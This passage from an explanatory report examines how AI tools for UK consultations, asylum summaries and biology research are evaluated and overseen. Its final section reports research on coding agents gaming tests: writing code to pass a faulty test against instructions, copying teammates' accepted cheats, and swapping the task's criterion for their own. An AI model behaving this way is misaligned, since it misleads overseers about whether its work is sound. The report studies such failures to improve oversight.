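On the other hand, reviewers only need to find the themes that CAT missed. If it missed four of 15, reading 86 responses would be enough if each missed theme appeared in 5% of responses. This reduction would disappear if CAT tended to miss the rarer themes. The department tells reviewers to treat the calculator's figure as a starting point and to keep reading if they are still finding new themes.

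CAT reads every response, so it can find rare points that a small human sample would probably miss. Officials reviewed the golden insights, and 90% of those on the final list came from CAT. But the officials started from CAT's suggestions and read only a sample of responses, so they had little chance of finding rare points it had missed. The blind test doesn't show how often CAT missed such points, because it combined rare and common themes in one score.

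### Why blind review matters

The Department for Transport used two methods to test how well CAT assigns themes. In the blind test, people and CAT labelled the same responses separately. In the live pilots, researchers saw CAT's labels and changed the ones they disagreed with.

| | People worked blind | People corrected CAT's answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
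| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Most of the difference is in precision. People who worked without seeing CAT's answers did not choose about 29% of the themes it assigned, whereas people correcting its answers removed only about 4%. One explanation is that they were anchored by the answers they were correcting.

The two tests used different data, however, so anchoring may explain only part of the gap. In the blind test, online workers produced most of the labels, for questions the Turing Institute had written. People also drew up the themes for that test, whereas in the live pilots CAT applied themes it had largely proposed itself. On the three blind-test questions that the department's own researchers labelled, CAT scored 0.71, 0.86 and 0.90.

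An experiment in which different groups labelled the same texts, with or without labels suggested by an AI model, gives better evidence of anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to label quotations from community discussions. The main set had 200 quotations about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each one, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

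GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against people who worked without help and 0.79 when measured against people who had seen its suggestions as a line of text, although its answers were the same. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the discussions. People working without them found four quotations in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people who saw them found 19, making one of the rarest motives one of the most common.

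The higher score may partly reflect real improvement, since a suggestion can help people notice something they would have missed. Blind labels can also be wrong. The Department for Transport notes that human analysts may have overlooked some of the themes CAT identified. A blind score can therefore understate a tool's accuracy, while a score based on corrected answers tends to overstate it. To separate the two effects, a third person could judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the AI.

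Schroeder and colleagues also warn that online workers may be easier to influence than experts, and the models they used are now old. Even so, their result casts doubt on the idea that showing the AI's answer first saves time. People who saw suggestions were no faster than people who didn't, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

### Comparing CAT with people who worked blind

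The blind data also allow a fairer comparison between CAT and people. The Department for Transport reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Zero means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Adjusting for chance matters because most themes are absent from most responses. If a response mentions two of 15 themes, a tool that assigned none would still be right about 13 (87%).

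On each of the Turing Institute's eight questions, CAT agreed with the online workers slightly more than they agreed with one another. On the question with the most agreement, kappa was 0.56 between CAT and the workers and 0.54 among the workers. This is good evidence that CAT matches online workers at the task.

The comparison with professional researchers is less favourable but rests on very little data. On one question about transport strategy, two researchers working separately had a kappa of 0.77 on 50 responses, while CAT's was 0.60. The researchers had built the list of themes together, which probably helped them to agree. On a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, CAT scored higher than people (0.92 against 0.75), but there the researcher had corrected CAT's answers.

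In the blind test, CAT's ranking of themes was fairly close to the human ranking, with an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. The lowest correlation was 0.51, on a question where many themes were almost equally common, so small errors could reorder them.

### What this means for Consult

Every reviewer in the Pathways to Work evaluation saw Consult's answers first. The Incubator for AI says that the two reviewers in the double review worked independently, but they were independent only of each other. Consult's score of 0.816 should therefore be compared with CAT's 0.93, and there is no large published test of Consult to compare with CAT's blind score of 0.75. The reviewers added themes much more often than they removed them, which fits the pattern in CAT's results, although the Incubator suggests that people may have been more inclined than Consult to include a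 theme.

Showing both reviewers Consult's answer also affects the human baseline. It can draw the reviewers closer together, which would make 0.710 higher than a blind score. But it also favours Consult in the comparison, because each reviewer starts from Consult's answer and edits it. Unless the reviewers make the same edits, they will usually end up closer to Consult than to each other, since both sets of edits can add to the difference between them.

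An earlier evaluation shows this effect. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The comparison is uneven because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* page reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses. If 64% and 69% are the figures for the two groups, both groups kept Consult's themes for about 50% of responses (64 + 69 − 83).

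| What the two groups did | Share of responses |
|---|---:|
| Both kept Consult's themes | 50% |
| One kept them and the other changed them | 33% |
| Both made the same change | 5% |
| Both made changes, but different ones | 12% |

If every change corrected a real error, Consult was completely right on at most half the responses. If the only real errors were the ones that both groups corrected in the same way, it could have been right on up to 95%. More reviews of the same kind would not narrow this range much, because they can't show whether a reviewer who kept an answer agreed with it or just didn't question it.

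The low scores on the Pathways to Work campaign answers show that reviewers did not accept everything. A fairly small blind sample would show how much Consult influenced them. For example, reviewers could label 50 of the 200 responses in each drift check before seeing Consult's themes. Across 17 questions, that would be 850 responses, or about 14 hours' work at a minute each. Staff could also deliberately assign wrong themes to some responses and have reviewers check them, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for AI agents.

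The same problem affects tests for bias. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for people who did not. The similar scores are reassuring, but if Consult misread some disabled people's answers in a plausible way, reviewers might have missed it. The Department for Transport used blind labels in its bias test and found no consistent difference between groups. However, its respondents came from an online research platform, and only about a tenth had a main language other than English.

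### Why the model's confidence didn't help to find errors

People could check far fewer responses if the tool could flag doubtful answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). When CAT checks whether a theme applies, the model outputs "True" or "False", so developers can see the probability of that answer. The Department for Transport expected lower probabilities for answers that people thought were wrong, which would have let it tell users which results were uncertain.

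Instead, the models assigned near-certain probabilities to every answer that the department tested, including the wrong ones. According to the department, the probability measures how likely the model is to write "True" after those instructions, not how likely the theme is to apply. If CAT had escalated every answer with a probability below 90% to a person, it would have escalated almost none, however many were wrong.

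The department suggests using disagreement between models instead. CAT already has several models vote, and a split vote might identify a response that an expert should check. The department has not reported testing this, and the method would miss any error that all the models share.

The Scottish results suggest the simpler approach of looking for themes that Consult often assigns wrongly. On the question where the top two themes changed places, reviewers removed theme A from 84 of the 318 responses to which Consult had assigned it. Anyone who checked 20 of the 318 at random would almost certainly have found an error, and probably about five. Officials could then have clarified the theme's description and run the assignment again. Makinson and colleagues likewise suggest trying the assignment on a sample before officials sign off the list.

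CAT's users receive a confidence interval for each theme's share of responses, which shows how the share might change if a different set of people had responded. The department calculates it by repeatedly drawing new samples from CAT's finished results and recording how much the shares vary. The interval doesn't account for errors CAT makes in assigning themes.

With 25,600 responses, the interval for a theme at 10% would be about 9.6% to 10.4%. CAT's recall (0.90) and precision (0.71) in the blind test imply that it assigned roughly 27% more themes than people did. At that rate, CAT would find a theme in nearly 13% of responses when people found it in 10%, an error several times larger than the interval's margin of about 0.4 percentage points.

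### Use and criticism since the evaluations

No newer published evaluation of either tool settles these questions. As of July 2026, the most recent Consult evaluation on the Incubator for AI's list was from September 2025. The Department for Transport published its results for CAT in December 2025. In September 2026, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team was testing Consult on a few live consultations, was accepting no new ones, and planned a wider release for 2027.

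How much people will check by then is undecided. The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every response but did not yet trust Consult enough to drop human checks altogether. The Water Commission's experts spent 22 hours checking results, which would be enough for about 4,000 of the 50,000 responses at about 20 seconds each. The team also read the responses from key organisations in detail. When officials used Consult's software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, they found the main themes faster but still had to read every response to write their report.

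People also have a legal reason to keep reading the responses themselves. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledges concerns about whether a department that relies on AI has properly read and considered every response, and even a very accurate count might not resolve them. Members of the public who discussed Consult in 18 sessions during 2025 strongly supported it, but one of the things they welcomed was its built-in human oversight.

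*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes University of Cambridge research in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle used AI to analyse 63 United Nations documents in four ways. They found no technical test that could decide which method to use, and they argue that officials must weigh speed, cost, depth and oversight themselves. Similarly, an F1 score can show how consistently a tool applies a list of themes, but officials still have to decide whether "accessible travel" should be one theme or separate themes for buses, trains and taxis.

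Checking samples also can't correct a consultation that asks the wrong questions. Benefits and Work's *Green Paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics* points out that Pathways to Work did not ask about some of its most disputed proposals, including tighter rules for personal independence payment, a disability benefit. Only 14,763 people answered the department's questions, while about 33,200 replied through surveys written by other organisations. Reviewers who checked only answers to the department's questions could have found every sorting error in them and still missed what most respondents said.

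## AI summaries of asylum interviews in Britain

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses an AI tool called Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) to condense the transcript of an asylum interview, which can exceed 50 pages, for the caseworker who will decide the claim. The tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions.

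### What the pilot measured

The Home Office tried the tool in two eight-week phases in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The tool was given to 60 caseworkers in the first phase and 45 in the second, and 15 worked without it in each phase. The caseworkers logged their own times, on 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

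These results cover only summaries that had passed a check. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and withdrew 9% because they were inaccurate or lacked information. Those cases went ahead without a summary. The 23-minute figure excludes the specialists' time. The evaluation doesn't separate false statements from missing facts or grade how serious they were.

The specialists may also have missed some errors. Of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey after the first phase, six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) relays a report by the news site Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. If these caseworkers meant summaries that the specialists had approved, the specialists missed many errors.

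The Home Office also compared the quality of sampled decisions from each group, found similar results, and concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality. The pilot was too small to support that conclusion. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size, but if assessors had reviewed all 429 logged cases and found about half satisfactory, the difference between the groups would still have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A fall of five points could easily have gone unnoticed. The pilot was also too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between kinds of claimant.

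Researchers interviewed caseworkers to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries. None of the 11 interviewed after the second phase thought a summary had influenced their decision, but people affected by automation bias may not know it.

### Checks since the rollout

The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026, and specialists now check a sample of summaries instead of every one. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 45 (22%) failed the first assessment. The specialists examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. If the sample was random, the 95% interval for that 15% runs from about 11% to 20%.

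Open Rights Group objects that specialists checked only 203 summaries, or 0.3% of the total. That percentage is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases handled in those months, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. A sample of 203 is large enough to show that faults are common, but checking so small a share does little to stop faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. At a rate of 0.3%, specialists see about three of every 1,000 faulty summaries, and caseworkers receive the other 997 unchecked.

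Comparing the 22% or 15% with the pilot's 9% may not show whether the tool has become worse, because the specialists may not have applied the same test. Under the current marking rule, quoted by Illingworth (2026) in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a score of 2 or below for consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail a summary by itself. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to withdraw a summary. The newer figures may therefore leave out some summaries that the pilot's specialists would have rejected.

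Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. This count is a poor measure of how many summaries were bad, because caseworkers can only report faults they notice.

### Why a good average doesn't protect the individual

Suppose a claimant tells the interviewer that police arrested them in 2019 and again in 2022. The summary mentions only the first arrest, and the caseworker refuses the claim because the claimant seems to have lived safely since 2019. Perfect summaries of the next 99 interviews would not help this claimant. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a consultation because officials use the total, but caseworkers decide each asylum claim separately, so an invented arrest in one person's summary cannot offset a missing arrest in another's.

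An average can also hide a group for whom the tool works badly. If 90% of claimants had the most common kinds of case, and the tool produced faulty summaries for 8% of them and 18% of everyone else, the overall rate would be 9%.

False statements at least give a caseworker something to check. RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian state agency's account of a Guardian report, describes a refusal of asylum to a woman and child from Morocco that relied on a document invented by AI. Anyone who had looked for the document could have discovered that it didn't exist. (Which AI system invented it is not known, and it need not have been either of the Home Office's approved tools.)

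When a summary omits something, the caseworker has no statement to check. An interview in which the applicant describes two arrests could produce the same summary as one in which the applicant describes only one, so even an experienced, careful caseworker who reads only the summary can't tell which interview took place. A caseworker who also conducted the interview might remember the second arrest, but memory is unreliable after weeks and many other interviews.

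The Home Office responds that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, as the minister Alex Norris told Parliament in April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This goes too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the details faster, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But the evaluation didn't measure how much of each transcript they read, so it doesn't show whether they read faster or skipped parts.

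Caseworkers also have reasons to skip the full transcript. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the official report of the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, includes a July 2025 survey in which 84% of 252 caseworkers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output. The Home Office could use closed cases to test whether caseworkers follow the reading rule. It could remove one decisive fact from each summary, give caseworkers the summary and the full transcript, and count how many use the fact in their decisions.

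### Auditing a summary claim by claim

A single pass or fail mark conceals what went wrong. A claim-by-claim audit compares the summary with the transcript in both directions.

The auditor first splits the summary into claims that can each be true or false separately. "Police arrested the claimant in March 2019 and held them for three days" contains at least three: the arrest, its date and the length of detention. For each claim, the auditor looks for a passage in the transcript that supports it. A claim is unsupported if the transcript contradicts it or does not mention it.

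The auditor then lists the material facts in the transcript, meaning those that could affect the decision, and marks whether each one appears in the summary. The list should come from someone who has not yet read the summary. Two people can split the job.

An invented result might look like this:

| Direction of the check | Items | Passed | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims in the summary that the transcript supports | 20 | 19 | 95% |
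| Material facts in the transcript that the summary includes | 12 | 10 | 83% |

These two shares are precision and recall, and they would give an F1 score of about 0.89. That might be good enough for counting consultation themes, but here one of the two missing facts could be the 2022 arrest. The auditor should therefore keep the shares separate and record how each error could have affected the decision.

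High accuracy on individual claims still leaves many flawed summaries. If a summary contains 20 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

Nearly one summary in five then contains at least one false claim. For 95% of summaries to be free of false claims, the tool would need to get about 99.7% of claims right. Summaries can omit facts too. If the transcript also has 10 material facts and the summary includes each with an independent probability of 98%, all 10 appear in 82% of summaries, and only about 67% of summaries are both correct and complete.

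Errors are unlikely to be independent. If the tool confuses two brothers, it may get several claims wrong at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer summaries. With 99% accuracy on each of 20 claims, the share of wholly correct summaries could range from 80%, if no summary had more than one error, to 99%, if every faulty summary had all 20 claims wrong. An auditor therefore needs to count faulty summaries as well as faulty claims.

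The tool's designers left transcript references out of the summaries during the pilot to reduce technical complexity. This made the audit slower than necessary, because anyone checking a claim had to search for the passage. With a page number beside each claim, a caseworker could check most of them in seconds. References would do little to help find omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no page number beside it.

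Another AI model could do part of the audit by finding passages that support the summary, which is a narrow task, and a person can quickly confirm the quotations. Finding omissions is harder to delegate, because the model must first decide which facts matter, and it may overlook the same ones as the tool that wrote the summary. In an informal test of four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, Illingworth found that the errors had gone but the omissions remained. The test covered answers to questions rather than summaries.

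The Home Office could test how well an AI checker detects omissions by deleting one material fact from each of 100 complete summaries. If the checker detected 60 of the deletions and raised no false alarms, an audit in which it reported omissions in 6% of summaries would suggest that about 10% actually had them.

### Which cases need the full transcript

Home Office rules require that caseworkers should read the full transcript in every case, but nobody can easily verify that they do. Where an error in the summary would do the most damage, the department could require caseworkers to record a check and cite transcript passages in the decision.

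Checking proposed refusals comes first, because a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution. The check matters particularly when the caseworker doubts the claimant's honesty. Before writing in a refusal letter that the claimant never mentioned a second arrest, the caseworker must look for it in the transcript, because the summary may have omitted it. The caseworker must also check the transcript before relying on an inconsistency between two dates, because the tool may have got either date wrong.

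Cases with more than one interview also need a full reading, since a later interview may correct or add to an earlier one. According to Tuckett, almost 18% of interviews completed between October 2024 and June 2025 required a further interview. A case also needs a full reading if an audit finds an unsupported claim or a missing material fact, or if the claimant has corrected the interview record.

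Decisions to grant asylum can also be unsound. In a 2025 exercise that Tuckett describes, a Home Office team examined 47 of them and found that 37 lacked sufficient evidence. Checking decisions would use up some of the time that the summaries save. If half of all cases were refusals and checking each refusal took the full 23 minutes saved, the average saving would fall to about 11 or 12 minutes.

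### People make mistakes too

Defenders of the tool can fairly reply that human summaries also contain errors, and human casework is also flawed. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that only 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, though the Home Office's own figure was 62%. They found that relevant facts were poorly recorded and assessed. There were also problems among the people who check quality. When senior caseworkers reviewed technical specialists' work on decisions, 38% of the results were satisfactory.

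These figures don't include an error rate for human summaries, so they can't show whether the tool is better or worse than caseworkers. A fair test would have both summarise the same transcripts, and have someone mark the summaries without knowing which were the tool's. The two kinds of summary also fail differently. A caseworker who writes a summary has read the transcript and may remember the second arrest even if the summary omits it, while one who is given the tool's summary may never have read about the arrest.

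The reply is a good argument against demanding perfection from the tool but a weaker one against auditing it, because further losses matter more when facts are already being lost at the interview. The inspectors saw cases where interviewers asked claimants to limit their answers or explored material facts inadequately, and an audit of the summaries can't recover a fact that never reached the transcript.

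### Claimants and the law

Claimants are best placed to spot an omission because they know what they said. They can correct the interview record but, as Illingworth points out, they can't see the summary. The Home Office doesn't tell them that it has used AI on their claims. Showing them the summary would add a check by people with a strong reason to read it closely, though claimants without a lawyer or a good translation would benefit less.

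In March 2026, three barristers concluded in a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group that failing to tell claimants about the tool was likely to be unlawful. They also warned that giving claimants no chance to correct inaccurate summaries could breach data protection law. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* presented the opinion as opening the way to legal challenges by claimants. The opinion doesn't bind a court, however, and no court challenge to the tool appears to have been reported by late 2026.

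Outside scrutiny has been limited. In June, the Information Commissioner decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office was entitled to withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots. Open Rights Group has called for the department to suspend both asylum tools and commission an independent audit, but the department has no plans to do so. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information in the autumn while choosing its inspection topics for 2027, but would not confirm which topics it was considering. The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

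## Auditing how AI agents reached their results in a biology laboratory

An AI agent can reach a correct answer by a method that would give a wrong one next time. Passi and Singh (2026) describe such a case in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on their fieldwork for Data & Society, a research organisation that studies the social effects of technology. In a computational biology laboratory, biologists and computer scientists test coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on ordinary research tasks, like running an analysis or drawing a plot. They let the agent finish, then examine its output and trace to find out whether it did the work in a way that scientists would accept.

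### A right answer from the wrong method

In one experiment, researchers filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Its figures fell within the team's tolerance, so it passed. When the team reviewed the agent's method, they found that it had used one fly with plenty of tracking data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The project's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

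Suppose three flies move at 6, 10 and 14 millimetres per second. An agent that measures only the second fly gets the correct average of 10, but one that measures only the first fly reports 6. Measuring one fly also doesn't show how much flies differ, which a scientist needs to know to judge whether the light had any effect.

Coding agents also sometimes succeed by luck. *AgentLens* (2026) examined coding runs that had passed their tests and found that 10.7% had done so through a weak process, such as brute-force attempts. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight AI models, so a model's pass rate is a poor guide to how soundly it works.

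Misaligned data can also produce a plausible but wrong result. Another of the laboratory's tasks is to label each moment of a fly's walk as stance (leg on the ground) or swing (leg in the air). The agent calculates the leg's speed, smooths it, and counts anything above a threshold as swing. It then has to keep only the periods when a second file shows the fly was walking. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without correcting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the plot looks normal. If each stance or swing lasted ten frames, one label in ten would be wrong. Ryo described this as a hazard to watch for, but Passi and Singh don't report a run in which it happened.

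### What a supervisor needs before, during and after the work

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowledge, observation, control and intervention. In the light experiment, a supervisor would have to know that agents take such shortcuts, observe that this agent had used one fly, have enough control to require an average for each fly, and intervene before anyone relied on the result. Being able to pause an agent is little help to a supervisor who can't tell when to do it. Passi and Singh say that builders nevertheless concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

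Steering means limiting what the agent can access and telling it how to proceed before it starts, so the user has to anticipate its mistakes. The laboratory team debated how much of the scientific method to put in the prompt. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. A sparse prompt left the agent to choose more of the method itself. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run. Rachel's concern doesn't apply to a laboratory that only wants a correct result, but writing out every step takes up much of the time that delegation should save.

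Agents may also ignore clear instructions. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 97 long analyses of biological data and grouped failures with similar causes. For 11 of the 12 models, 22% to 34% of the grouped failures involved the agent replacing the task's criterion with its own. For example, an agent might test only a list of genes it had written itself when the task called for the whole dataset.

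A supervisor monitoring work in progress needs signs that reveal a problem while there is still time to act. Ryo checks a plot of the fly's two front legs, which should move in opposite directions as it walks. If the lines rise and fall together, something has gone wrong before the agent assigns any labels. Checking the plot takes seconds, while interpreting a scrolling log of every action would take much longer. But the plot would still look right if the labels were shifted by one frame, so it can't replace other checks.

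People also seem to do little monitoring of this kind. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one technology company. Most never set out to look at the agent's reasoning while it worked. One reported having to stop the agent, change the prompt and start again, because it rarely got back on track after a correction. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which may have made watching seem unnecessary.

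Auditing afterwards gives people time to investigate, and it is how the team discovered that the analysis was based on a single fly. But it can't prevent harm that occurs before the audit, and it depends on records that people can interpret. Many of the developers saved time by treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct, a standard by which they would have accepted the single-fly analysis.

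### What a usable trace records

Records of the process can reveal faults that aren't visible in the final result. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had an AI auditor check research by other AI systems for flawed methods. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

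A usable trace contains the user's request, the agent's messages, every tool call with its exact inputs, and what each tool returned. In the light experiment, a reviewer could compare the request, which concerned all the flies, with the tool calls, which used data from only one fly. The trace should also identify the versions of the data, model and code so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

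When an agent acts outside its own workspace, the trace should also distinguish between sending a command, the command taking effect and the system saving the result, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends. If a program crashes just after an agent orders a payment and the trace contains only the order, nobody can tell whether the customer received the money or whether it is safe to try again.

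The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than a record of its actions. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, so they can't replace that record. Explanations can still suggest what to check. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a feature to a Python library and wrote that developers' custom conversion rules would still work. A reviewer tested this claim with a rule that should always return 999, and the new feature returned 1.

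### Why reading every trace is not feasible

Even simple tasks can leave long traces. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which a system of five agents had to work out, of the US cities where presidents were born, which two are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Scientific work takes many more steps. Some agents in Shaked and Nagisetty's tests averaged as many as 350 tool calls per task. A reviewer who spent half a minute on each call would need almost three hours, whether approving the calls beforehand or reading the trace later. The advantage of reading the trace later is that the agent doesn't have to wait for approval.

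Reading the full trace of an agent's work doesn't always reveal many more problems than reading its code. Luo, Gao and colleagues gave AI reviewers code that agents had written and counted how many of 882 problems the reviewers found. The reviewers found 23% on average from the code alone and 26% with the full trace, which helped in only four of six set-ups. A condensed map of the trace, linked to the evidence, raised the average to 30%. People might use traces differently, but these results suggest that a supervisor with limited time should start with a condensed version and open the full trace when something looks wrong.

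### Why agents' errors cluster

Supervisors who can't read everything have to sample, and a sample is less informative when errors come in groups. Errors group together partly because an agent builds on its own mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example in which four visible defects trace back to one planning error. In *OmicsBench*, every model scored lower on steps that depended on its earlier answers.

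Agents that run on the same model also tend to repeat the same mistakes. When Shaked and Nagisetty ran each task three times, the scores varied little. They averaged the three scores for each task, because counting the runs as separate tasks would have overstated the certainty of the results. Different models also failed in broadly similar ways. One of the interviewed developers gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more if they agreed, but these similarities weaken that check because both agents might have made the same mistake.

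Agents can also copy errors from one another when they share a workspace, as the next experiments show.

### How cheating spread among agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which deliberately expected the wrong answer. Passi and Singh also mention flawed references as a source of misleading results. Correct code failed the faulty test, so an agent could pass it only by writing code to produce the wrong answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

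In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In later experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Agents sometimes copied a cheat even after it had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) also cheated. The record available to these agents still contained code that passed the faulty test.

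Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the spread depended on the task, and on the second of two problems all 3,055 submissions followed the rule.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. In another experiment, 82% cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

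These rates don't predict how often cheating spreads in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and most agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid changed only what agents saw and kept the models the same, so the experiments are good evidence that one accepted error can cause many others.

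### How clustering shrinks a sample

Suppose the insurer described earlier uses thousands of agents, and its clerks check 20 outputs from each of 50 agents, or 1,000 in total. How much the clerks learn from this sample depends on how similar each agent's outputs are. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, written *ρ*. It is 0 if outputs from the same agent are no more alike than outputs from different agents, and 1 if each agent gets everything right or everything wrong.

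The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the estimated error rate. With *m* outputs from each agent:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

The second term grows with *m* because each output partly duplicates the information in the agent's other *m* − 1 outputs. With 20 outputs per agent and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 outputs therefore carry as much information as about 149 independent ones (1,000 / 6.7). If the clerks find errors in 10% of the outputs, the margin of error is about 4.8 percentage points instead of 1.9. If they find no errors, the upper bound from the rule of three rises from 0.3% to roughly 2%.

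The correlation could be much higher where agents copy one another. Suppose 30% of teams have an accepted cheat in their record, and agents cheat at the rates Vaid found, 94% in those teams and 4% in the others. The overall rate is then 31%. Differences between teams account for about 80% of the variance (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9² divided by 0.31 × 0.69), so *ρ* is about 0.8. A sample of 1,000 outputs, 20 from each team, would estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 62 independent outputs.

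### Spreading a sample across agents

Clerks can learn more from the same number of outputs by taking fewer from each agent. With a correlation of 0.3, the options for a sample of 1,000 are:

| Outputs per agent | Agents sampled | Design effect | Equivalent independent outputs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1.3 | 769 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 20 | 50 | 6.7 | 149 |
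| 100 | 10 | 30.7 | 33 |

Checking one output from each agent is best if every check takes the same time. But a clerk may need 30 minutes to understand what an agent was doing and then only three minutes to check each of its outputs. Checking five outputs from one agent then takes 45 minutes and gives about as much information as checking 2.3 independent outputs, or about 20 minutes per independent output. The figure is 33 minutes with one output per agent and 30 minutes with 20, so about five per agent is a sensible number.

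The clerks should also spread the sample across different prompts, models, shared records and anything else that agents have in common. If 1,000 agents all read the same record, their errors aren't independent, even if the clerks choose only one output from each. The clerks should sample from many teams before taking more agents from the same team.

Clustering matters less if the clerks sample from every agent. If the insurer has only 50 agents and the clerks check 20 outputs from each, the sample describes that day's work at least as well as 1,000 independent outputs would. The sample is still a weak guide to how another 50 agents would perform.

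The results can show whether errors cluster in certain agents. If 10% of outputs are wrong and errors are independent, about six of the 50 agents should have no errors among their 20 outputs. If 30 agents have none, the errors are concentrated in the other 20. When clerks find an error, they should check more of that agent's work, and the work of any agents that could read that work. They should leave these extra checks out of the estimated error rate because they didn't choose them at random. They should also read the trace for some of the sampled outputs, since a check of the figures alone would have passed the analysis based on one fly.

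### Who takes the blame

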